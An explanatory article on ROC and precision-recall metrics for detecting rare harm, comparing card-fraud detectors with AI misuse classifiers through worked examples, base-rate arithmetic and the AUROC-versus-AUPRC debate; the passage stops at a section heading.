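# Precision-recall and ROC metrics for detecting rare harm: card fraud detectors and AI misuse filters compared

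## What do ROC and precision-recall curves measure?

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves and precision-recall curves are graphs that show how well a classifier separates the cases being sought from all others. Both suit classifiers that give each case a score, with people deciding separately how high a score calls for action. Engineers use them to evaluate medical tests, network intrusion detectors, card fraud detectors and, more recently, misuse filters, which score requests, replies or whole conversations on an AI platform for prohibited harm. Card fraud and AI misuse each make up a tiny part of the traffic, and when the cases sought are that rare, the two graphs can give very different impressions of the same classifier.

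### From a score to an action

OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that takes in text and images. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment or advice on illicit acts, along with an overall yes-or-no flag. The developer decides whether to filter out the content, send it to a reviewer, or act against the account. Anthropic applies filters to its own Claude models. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request to two of these models, along with anything else the model reads, such as files and search results. Depending on the category, the system blocks a flagged request or hands it to a less capable model. Sometimes a flag has no effect that the user could notice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a low-compute first filter screens all traffic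 and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one.

A card-fraud detector processes payments in much the same way. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers. Two sets of fixed rules can stop a payment within milliseconds, before authorisation. Scoring rules and a model learned from data then rate the payment in near real time and may block the card. Human investigators are the last layer. In an example from Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a payment with a risk score of 68 counts as "elevated" and goes into a queue for manual review.

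The operator of a classifier chooses its threshold. Stripe lets merchants change the score at which its system blocks a payment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. Nearly all of these conversations are harmless, so this choice roughly fixes how often the filter refuses harmless conversations. The paper labels whole exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply, so a "case" there is an exchange, whereas for a card issuer it is a payment.

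### Four outcomes

Take a filter that catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Give it a million cases, of which 100 are harmful. Every case falls into one of four cells (counts rounded):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 (false positives, FP) | 998,900 (true negatives, TN) | 999,900 |
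| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The basic measures are all ratios of these counts:

- The base rate, or prevalence, written π, is the share of all cases that are truly harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 0.1%.
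- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 1,090, or about 8%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly: (TP + FP) / all cases, or about 0.11%.

Readers easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. Both have the 1,000 false alarms as their numerator, but the false positive rate divides them by all harmless traffic, which gives 0.1% here, while the share of false flags divides them by all flags, which gives 92%.

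Here, "truly" means according to each case's reference label, the judgement that the evaluator treats as the truth. The label may come from a human reader, a chargeback (a payment reversed after the cardholder disputes it) or a stronger model.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is of little use here. The Fraud Detection Handbook points out that when 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a dummy model that calls everything genuine will score very well. In the table above, a filter that never flags anything would get more cases right than the actual filter, 999,900 compared with 998,990.

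### Ten payments and two curves

All of these measures except the base rate change when the threshold moves. Each threshold gives one pair of recall and false positive rate, the classifier's operating point, and a curve collects the points for all thresholds. A small example in Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* has ten payments, two of them fraudulent. The detector gives the frauds scores of 0.9 and 0.35. The eight genuine payments get 0.45, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Lowering the threshold step by step produces this:

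| Flag scores of at least | Frauds caught | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.35 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 100% | 62.5% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 7 | 100% | 87.5% | 22% |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, and rises to 50% recall with the first fraud. Two false alarms then move it right to a 25% false positive rate. The second fraud raises it to the top edge, which it follows to the top right corner, where the detector flags everything. The curve can never fall, because lowering the threshold only adds flags. A perfect detector's curve would go up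 the left edge and then along the top.

The precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis, and it can rise as well as fall. Precision is 100% when the detector has caught the first fraud, falls to 33% after the two false alarms, and rises to 50% with the second fraud. Both frauds have then been caught, so flagging more payments only lowers precision, and the curve drops down the right-hand edge to 20%, the share of fraud among the ten payments.

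Straight lines can join the points of a ROC curve but not those of a precision-recall curve. An operator who tosses a coin for each case to choose between two thresholds will land, on average, halfway along the straight line between their ROC points. The resulting precision, however, is generally not halfway between the two thresholds' precisions. Tossing a coin between the thresholds 0.9 and 0.35 gives on average 1.5 frauds caught and one false alarm, so recall is 75% and precision is 60%, whereas a straight line on the precision-recall graph would put precision at 75%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the correct curved interpolation. The Handbook recommends drawing steps.

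### What the two areas mean

To compare classifiers by a single number, researchers usually use the area under a curve. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (a fraud or a harmful request) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The ten payments include two frauds and eight genuine payments, which make 16 pairs. The fraud scored 0.9 ranks above all eight genuine payments and the fraud scored 0.35 ranks above six, so the detector orders 14 of the 16 pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.875. Uninformative scores would order half the pairs correctly on average, so the baseline is 0.5.

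Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this interpretation to radiology, crediting Green and Swets with the underlying result. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing all 2,958 pairs of one image from each group gave 0.893, exactly the area under the ROC curve drawn with straight lines. The proof needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives no information about where a sensible threshold might lie.

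Average precision is the usual way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It adds up the precision at each threshold where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise. In the example, the first fraud adds half the recall at 100% precision and the second adds the other half at 50%, so the average precision is 0.75. This number has no equally simple interpretation as a probability.

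The chance level of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also depends on the base rate, π. If the scores are unrelated to fraud, any threshold flags about the same share of frauds as of genuine payments. Precision then equals π at every level of recall, so the curve is a flat line at height π and the area under it is π. This chance level is 0.2 for the ten payments and 0.0001 for traffic with one harmful case in 10,000, so an AUPRC of 0.2 would be no better than chance on the first and 2,000 times chance on the second. AUPRC figures from datasets with different base rates therefore can't be compared directly. Whether AUPRC is nonetheless the better summary for rare positives is disputed.

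### Where the base rate enters

How precision depends on the base rate follows directly from the table of outcomes. Among N cases there are πN harmful and (1 − π)N harmless ones. The filter flags TPR · πN of the harmful cases and FPR · (1 − π)N of the harmless. Precision is the first of these counts divided by their sum, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag. The ROC curve, by contrast, does not depend on π, because recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. If we replace each of the eight genuine payments with ten copies, the ROC curve does not change and its area remains 0.875. But the second fraud then ranks behind 20 false alarms instead of two, and average precision drops from 0.75 to about 0.55. Saito and Rehmsmeier make the same point with 20 cases. A classifier with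 a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% has a precision of 60% when half the cases are positive and 33% when a quarter are, while its accuracy is 60% both times.

With rare harm the effect is far larger. Here is the filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate again, on a million cases at four base rates:

| Base rate | Harmful cases | Caught | False alarms | Flag rate | Precision |
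|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 0.172% (a standard card-fraud dataset) | 1,720 | 1,548 | 998 | 0.25% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

All four rows are the same point on the same ROC curve. In the bottom row, a reviewer would open about 1,100 flagged cases for each harmful one. Harm is a hundred times rarer in the last row than in the row above it, but the flag rate is almost the same because nearly every flag in both rows is a false alarm.

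The formula is easier to calculate mentally using odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by TPR / FPR, which is 900 for this filter, so about half of its flags are right at a base rate of one in 900. For this filter, false positives affect precision more than missed cases do. At a base rate of one in 10,000, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth lifts it to 47%.

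The table is accurate only if recall and the false positive rate are the same in real traffic as in the test, and they may not be. A test set with many hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, will usually give a higher false positive rate than everyday chats would, and the formula cannot correct for that.

### The argument in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this arithmetic to software that monitors a network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

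Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, August 2000) describes a hypothetical small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if recall were perfect, and 58% if recall were a more realistic 70%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of real alarms falls to about 2%. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before that point. He based this on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such an experiment in computer security. Several of the published detectors he compared with his requirement had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close.

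The absence of a flag is weak evidence too. In the million cases of the first table, 99.999% of what the filter lets through is harmless, but the figure would still be 99.99% if the filter flagged nothing.

Axelsson conceded that his base rate was a guess and that ten log records was a somewhat arbitrary unit. The formula holds for other base rates and units, but the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on both choices. The choice of unit matters just as much for an AI platform. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, one in 50 of an abusive account's exchanges is harmful, and all accounts are equally active, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 for accounts and 1 in 500,000 for exchanges.

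Two decades on, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the fallacy still in effect and saw no clear understanding in the field of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), for example, describes a malicious-command detector whose developers met far more false positives than they had expected and only afterwards traced them to the base rate. The paper recommends having human analysts sift the alerts rather than tightening the detector much further and risking a missed attack. This is practical at a precision of 8%, when an analyst reads about a dozen alerts for each real one, but at 0.09% it would take a very large team.

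## Is the precision-recall area the better summary when positives are rare?

Machine-learning papers and tutorials commonly recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare. The usual reason is that the false positive rate divides false alarms by a huge number of harmless cases, so even many false alarms barely move the ROC curve. *VAE-Inf* (2026), on classifying imbalanced data, repeats the advice, and *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of bank customers, gives the same reason for emphasising AUPRC. In 2024, two groups of researchers argued that the advice is wrong as a general rule.

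### The simulations behind the advice

The best-known source on this question is the 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. They simulated classifiers at five levels of quality by drawing random scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. The ROC curves were the same at both ratios. At one threshold, one classifier had 50% recall and a 16% false positive rate. On the balanced data, that meant 500 correct flags and 160 false alarms, a precision of 76%. With ten times as many negatives, the same 500 correct flags came with 1,600 false alarms, and precision fell to 24%. They concluded that a reader of the ROC plot could easily mistake a poor classifier for a good one.

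They also compared two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. One ranked many positives at the very top, while the other mixed in more negatives there and made up for it further down. AUPRC was higher for the first, but this was also true on the balanced data, which suggests that the difference between AUPRC and AUROC isn't really due to rarity.

Their re-analysis of tools that search for microRNA genes (genes for short regulatory molecules) shows that the choice of metric can change which tool ranks best. On a test set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106, and it was the only tool with usable precision, about 25% at 25% recall. A biologist choosing by AUROC would have picked the wrong tool for making a short list of candidates.

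### When the two areas can disagree

Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves* that one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. This is because, on a single test set, a classifier that reaches the same recall with fewer false alarms has both a lower false positive rate and a higher precision. The two areas can therefore rank classifiers differently only when the curves cross, as they do for the two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8 and for some card-fraud detectors.

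Davis and Goadrich also warned against joining precision-recall points with straight lines, the error described in the previous section. Between two thresholds A and B, false alarms rise in proportion to the extra positives caught. If x is the number of extra positives after A, the correct curve is:

precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + x · (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A))

When positives are rare, drawing a straight line between points on a precision-recall curve can greatly overstate the area under it. Suppose a filter scores a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. It gives one harmful exchange the top score and all the other exchanges the same lower score. The curve then has only two points, one at 1% recall and 100% precision and the other at 100% recall and 0.01% precision. A straight line between them gives an area of about 0.5. The correct curve drops almost vertically after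 the first point, so its area is about 0.01.

### How each area weighs a false alarm

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what separates the two areas. Their Theorem 1 writes both in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / FR(t)]

Here t runs over the scores of the positive cases, and E is the average over those scores. FR(t), the firing rate, is the share of all cases scoring above t, which is the flag rate at that threshold. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flags that are false is (1 − π) · FPR / FR. Precision is one minus that share, and AUPRC is the average precision over all positives, which gives the second formula.

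We can check this on the ten payments from the previous section, counting a payment as flagged when it scores at least t. With t set to each fraud's score in turn, the false positive rates (FPR) are 0 and 0.25, and the flag rates (FR) are 0.1 and 0.4. The average false positive rate is 0.125, so AUROC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The ratios FPR / FR are 0 and 0.625, which average 0.3125. Multiplying that average by 0.8, the share of genuine payments, gives 0.25, so AUPRC is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Both figures match the earlier ones.

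The factor (1 − π) is the same for every classifier on a given test set, so only the division by the flag rate can affect which one scores higher. AUROC weighs all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those that occur when the classifier has flagged few cases, which are the ones near the top of the ranking.

Theorem 2 applies this to single corrections. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative case ranked directly above a positive one, and fixing it means swapping the two. According to the theorem, every fix raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more when the fix is at a higher score. Take ten exchanges in order of score, of which the harmful ones are at ranks 1, 3 and 8:

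| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful at ranks 1, 3 and 8 | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| After swapping ranks 2 and 3 | 0.762 | 0.792 |
| After swapping ranks 7 and 8 | 0.762 | 0.698 |

Each swap puts one more of the 21 harmful-harmless pairs in the right order and so raises AUROC by 1/21. The swap near the top raises average precision by 0.111 and the lower one by 0.018, a sixfold difference. If m of the P positives rank above a negative at rank k, swapping that negative with a positive at rank k + 1 adds (m + 1) / (P · k · (k + 1)) to average precision.

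This formula also shows that Theorem 2 has exceptions. If a ranking starts with four harmless cases, followed by three harmful, one harmless and one harmful, then swapping ranks 8 and 9 adds more to average precision (0.0139) than swapping ranks 4 and 5 (0.0125). Such exceptions occur only when harmless cases crowd the top of the ranking, as is likely with a weak filter for very rare harm.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on the classifier's use, whatever the base rate. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses such as early cancer screening, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Such screening uses a low threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking don't change which patients it misses. They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are the worse error and fairness between groups is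 not at stake, for example when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

A misuse filter only partly fits this scheme. Missing a request for help with a weapon may lead to serious harm, which is a reason to set a low threshold. But if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a low threshold would flag far more harmless traffic than the operator could block or review, so the filter has to flag only the exchanges it ranks highest. This favors AUPRC's weighting, or a measure that covers only the top of the ranking.

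McDermott and colleagues also traced how the advice spread. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of language models and found 424 that called AUPRC better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the precision-recall curve but never the area under it. Readers can look up the part of the curve that matters to them, but the area combines every part into one number.

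### Subgroups and types of harm

Theorem 3 concerns a test set with two groups that have different shares of positives. It assumes that scores in the group with fewer positives are calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of the cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. As the share of positives in that group approaches zero, it becomes almost certain that the fix that would raise AUPRC most lies entirely within the other group. This is because a calibrated classifier gives few high scores in a group with few positives. If one case in 10,000 is positive, at most one in 5,000 can score above 0.5. The group then has almost no cases at the top of the ranking, where fixes usually add most to AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues list the assumption of perfect calibration among the theorem's largest limitations.

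They tested the effect on artificial data with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, they fixed 50 mistakes one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the chosen area most. In a more realistic version, they took 25 steps, each time trying 15 shuffles that moved scores by up to three ranks and keeping the best. When they selected by AUROC, both groups improved together. When they selected by AUPRC, the 5% group improved more than the 1% group, which got worse in the shuffling version. They ran both versions on 20 random datasets, but these were tiny. In the shuffling version, each group had 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one positive.

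The effect was weaker on real data. The researchers trained many models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives. Where the shares differed more, AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and across all eight comparisons the effect grew with the gap (rank correlation 0.905). All these gaps were much smaller than the fivefold gap in the artificial data.

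On an AI platform, the groups could be kinds of traffic. Suppose 5% of marketing requests are spam and one in 10,000 chemistry questions is a request for help with a weapon. McDermott and colleagues did not study misuse filters, but their theorem implies that a pooled AUPRC may rise more when spam detection improves than when detection of weapons requests improves equally. This inference assumes that the scores are roughly calibrated.

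Pooling can also hide a filter's failure on a less common type of harm. This affects AUROC too, because both areas are averages over the positive cases. If a test set's positives are 990 spam requests and 10 weapons requests, a filter that ranks all 10 weapons requests at the bottom loses only about 0.01 on either area. Reporting each type of harm separately avoids both problems.

### The defence of the ROC curve

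In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Patterns, 2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues objected to the advice on different grounds. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same and the three kept their order, while AUPRC fell sharply as positives became rarer. Saito and Rehmsmeier had taken the same pattern as evidence that the ROC curve hides poor performance. Richardson and colleagues replied that it hides nothing, because the curve describes the classifier alone, while precision describes its performance on one dataset. Anyone who knows the base rate, they argued, can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve.

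The two sides agree on the numbers, and both have a point. People need a summary that doesn't depend on the base rate when they compare results from different test sets, but not when they choose between two filters for the same traffic.

AUROC stays the same only if the extra negatives resemble those already in the test set. Richardson and colleagues also took a real dataset that records which parts of an antibody bind to its target, and padded it with copies of the lowest-scoring negative. AUROC rose towards 1, while AUPRC did not change. The same happens if we add 80 genuine payments with a score of 0 to our ten payments. Both frauds outrank all the new payments, so AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.989 and average precision remains 0.75. Copying each genuine payment ten times, as in the previous section, instead left AUROC unchanged and lowered average precision to 0.55. A developer who pads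 a misuse test set with small talk can therefore report a higher AUROC without improving the filter.

Later papers have not settled the matter. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the gullet, cites McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither area is always preferable, and adds that neither shows how much work false alarms will create. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, see no consensus in their field. They also found that, with strong imbalance, random predictions could by chance reach an AUROC of about 0.75 in a single run, while AUPRC varied less. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because it gives no control over the share of flags that are false.

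Another criticism of AUROC is that it saturates. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) simulated events as rare as one in a million and found that AUROC no longer distinguished between models. This may be partly because of AUROC's scale. By Theorem 1, one minus AUROC is the average false positive rate, so an increase from 0.999 to 0.9999 looks negligible but is a tenfold reduction in false alarms.

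### Comparing test sets with different base rates

AUPRC values aren't directly comparable between test sets with different base rates. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the same classifier had an average precision of 0.918 when half the patients were positive and 0.463 when 5% were.

Dividing AUPRC by its chance level does not remove its dependence on the base rate. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1 at any base rate, so its ratio would be 2 on a balanced test and 10,000 on traffic with one harmful case in 10,000. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. None of these worked, because AUPRC falls with the base rate at a speed that depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

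Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, make the correction earlier, at each threshold. They work at the payments company Worldline, where the AUPRC of a fraud detector had fallen over time along with the share of fraud, so nobody could tell from it whether the detector had got worse. Their remedy is to choose a reference base rate, π₀, and to weight false positives as if the test set had that base rate:

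calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w · FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Replacing the counts with TPR and FPR gives π₀·TPR / (π₀·TPR + (1 − π₀)·FPR). This is the precision formula from the previous section with π₀ in place of π, so the real base rate no longer affects the result. Averaging calibrated precision as usual gives calibrated average precision. In the example where each genuine payment is copied ten times, a π₀ of 20% makes w equal to 0.1. The 20 false alarms ahead of the second fraud therefore count as two, and calibrated average precision is again 0.75.

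Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on a public card-fraud dataset in which 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. The older method discards random cases until the dataset has the desired base rate, calculates AUPRC, and repeats. The average of 1,000 such runs was very close to the formula's result, which takes only one step.

The suggested π₀ for monitoring a detector over time is the average share of fraud in past data. For planning a launch, it is the lowest share the operator expects. Setting π₀ to 50% for convenience can change which model ranks first. On four datasets with under 1% positives, AUPRC calibrated to 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary AUPRC. Calibration also can't add information that the test set lacks. In the ten-payment example, the top-scoring fraud has no false alarm above it, so its calibrated precision is 100% for any π₀, but eight genuine payments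 are far too few to measure a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

### Performance at the threshold in use

Both areas average over all thresholds, but an operator runs a filter at only one, or perhaps two. The table shows three imaginary filters with the same AUROC of 0.95. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow one with a higher mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the filter. The last column assumes one harmful case in 10,000.

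| Spread of harmful scores | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 85% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 5.8% |

The three filters are almost equally good at a false positive rate of 10%. At 0.1%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues allow on ordinary chats, one is nearly useless and another catches most of the harm.

Partial AUROC narrows the average to the part of the ROC curve that matters. It is the area under the curve from a false positive rate of 0 up to a chosen limit F. Because the raw area A is small, software usually applies the McClish correction, which puts chance at 0.5 and perfection at 1:

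scaled partial AUROC = ½ · (1 + (A − F²/2) / (F − F²/2))

Richardson and colleagues recommend this measure when only the top of the ranking matters. With F at 10%, it separated classifiers like the pair that had tied at 0.8 in Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations. Unlike AUPRC, it did not change with the base rate. On the antibody data, an advanced model scored 0.07 higher than a simple one on this measure, compared with only 0.02 higher on full AUROC.

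A limit of 10% is far too high for rare harm, however. Richardson and colleagues describe a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest choosing a model by partial AUROC up to a 10% false positive rate. At that rate, the model would let through close to 10,000 wrong candidates, about a hundred times as many as the researcher can test. For a misuse filter that is allowed to refuse 0.1% of harmless chats, F should be about 0.1%.

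Recall at a fixed low false positive rate is simpler still. The evaluator sets the threshold so that, say, 0.1% of harmless test cases are flagged, and reports the share of harmful cases above it. The evaluator can then use the precision formula to calculate the expected precision at any base rate from that share. The result depends heavily on the harmless cases near the threshold. If the test set has 1,000 harmless cases, a single unusual one determines where a 0.1% threshold falls.

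## How are card-fraud detectors measured?

Academic researchers mostly compare fraud detectors by the area under a curve. Banks and their suppliers count alerts, wrongly refused customers and money, because a score helps them only if somebody can act on it.

### From payment to phone call

The Fraud Detection Handbook describes five layers of control. The first is the terminal, which checks with the card issuer's server that the PIN is right, the card is active and the balance is large enough. The second is a set of blocking rules that investigators write by hand, for example to deny any internet payment on an unsecured website. These rules have to be very precise, because a payment that triggers one fails at once. The issuer authorises every payment that passes both layers.

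Before the scoring rules and the model rate an authorised payment, the system adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of earlier purchases. One scoring rule, also hand-written, gives a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. Because the payment has already gone through, a high score mainly helps prevent the next fraud on the same card.

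The most suspicious payments become alerts. For each alert, an investigator calls the cardholder and records the payment as genuine or fraudulent. This is slow, so a team can check only a few alerts a day. Investigators may also start to ignore alerts if too many are false. For payments with very high fraud scores, some newer systems skip the investigator and ask the cardholder by text message, which allows more checks but can make customers trust the bank less.

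### The Brussels dataset

Much of the research relies on one public dataset, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) created in a collaboration between the payments company Worldline and the Machine Learning Group of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. It holds 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492, or 0.172%, were fraudulent. It includes the time and amount of each payment, but for confidentiality the other original fields were replaced with 28 principal components, which are numerical combinations of those fields.

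The hosts' description, which OpenML (2019) reproduces, recommends AUPRC as the measure of performance and dismisses accuracy as meaningless for such unbalanced data.

Baisholan, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found the dataset in 32 of the 44 studies they reviewed. They accepted only studies that kept the original share of fraud in both training and testing, and they rejected 619 of the 663 papers that reached the last stage of screening. Some of the rejected papers had too few metrics or unclear data, but others had added artificial frauds or discarded genuine payments. If a researcher changes the test set in either of these ways, the measured precision applies to a share of fraud that no bank has.

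### How rare is card fraud now?

Even the original 0.172% is high by current standards. In the European Economic Area, 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. That is 0.015%, or one in about 6,500. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for payments in person. Machine Learning Mastery's *Imbalanced Classification with the Fraudulent Credit Card Transactions Dataset* quotes the dataset's creators as calling it a subset of online transactions, so the remote rate is the fairer comparison, and fraud in the dataset is two and a half times as common as that.

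The rate seems to have changed little since. SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* reports about nine million fraud cases across all payment types in the euro area in the second half of 2025. Banque de France's *Payments statistics* reports 83.5 billion non-cash payments for the same period, 57% of them by card. Cards accounted for 81% of fraudulent transactions in the first half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). If that share held, about 7.3 million of the 47.6 billion card payments were fraudulent, again 0.015%.

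The table applies these rates to a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, like the filter in the first section.

| Payments | Base rate | Precision | False alarms per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels dataset | 0.172% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Remote card payments, 2024 | 0.068% | 38% | 1.6 |
| All card payments, 2024 | 0.015% | 12% | 7 |
| Card payments in person, 2024 | 0.003% | 3% | 37 |

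A detector with 61% precision on the Brussels data could therefore have 38% precision on today's remote payments, even if it caught the same share of fraud and wrongly flagged the same share of legitimate payments.

However, the official rates probably understate how common fraud is among the transactions a detector scores, because they leave out fraud that banks stopped. British banks stopped more than twice as much card fraud by value in 2025 as they let through. Terminal checks and blocking rules catch some of the stopped fraud before a model scores it, so the base rate at the scoring stage lies between the rate of completed fraud and the rate of attempted fraud.

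### Why AUROC remained the usual measure

Researchers have only partly followed the advice to use AUPRC. Baisholan and colleagues found limited use of it and noted that earlier surveys of the field commonly relied on AUROC. The *Summary* of the Fraud Detection Handbook's chapter on metrics calls AUROC the most widely used measure for fraud detection systems.

It traces this to the difficulty of choosing the best threshold, which requires knowing what a missed fraud costs compared with a false alarm. The Fraud Detection Handbook describes these costs as "complex, if not impossible, to determine". AUROC doesn't require them because it covers all thresholds, but neither does AUPRC, so unknown costs can't be the whole explanation. AUROC's independence from the base rate probably also helped, since researchers compare results across datasets, many of them private, with different shares of fraud.

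The choice of metric can change which detector scores higher. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Credit Card Fraud Detection* tested XGBoost and random forest, two methods that combine many decision trees, on data from 2013. XGBoost had the higher AUROC (0.983 compared with 0.978), but random forest had the higher AUPRC (0.871 compared with 0.867). Both had an accuracy of 0.999. The gaps in AUROC and AUPRC are so small that a handful of cases could reverse them on a test set with a few hundred frauds or fewer.

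The Fraud Detection Handbook argues against AUROC because investigators can check only a small share of payments. Its test week has 58,264 simulated payments. A team that checks 100 a day can check 700 that week, or about 1%, so a false positive rate above 1% would produce more alerts than the team could handle. Real systems process hundreds of thousands to millions of payments a day, and the share that investigators can check is closer to 0.1%. Thresholds with a false positive rate above 0.1% are then useless to them, but they take up 99.9% of the ROC plot.

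In Europe, remote payments made up about 18% of card payments in 2024 but about 83% of card fraud, according to the EBA and ECB. A detector that flagged every remote payment and nothing else would have a recall of about 83% and a false positive rate of about 18%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.82. But it would flag 20 billion payments a year, and only about one in 1,500 of them would be fraudulent.

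The limit of 0.1% applies to alerts that a person has to check. A system that declines payments automatically or texts the cardholder can raise more false alarms, as long as not too many customers object.

### Two decision trees

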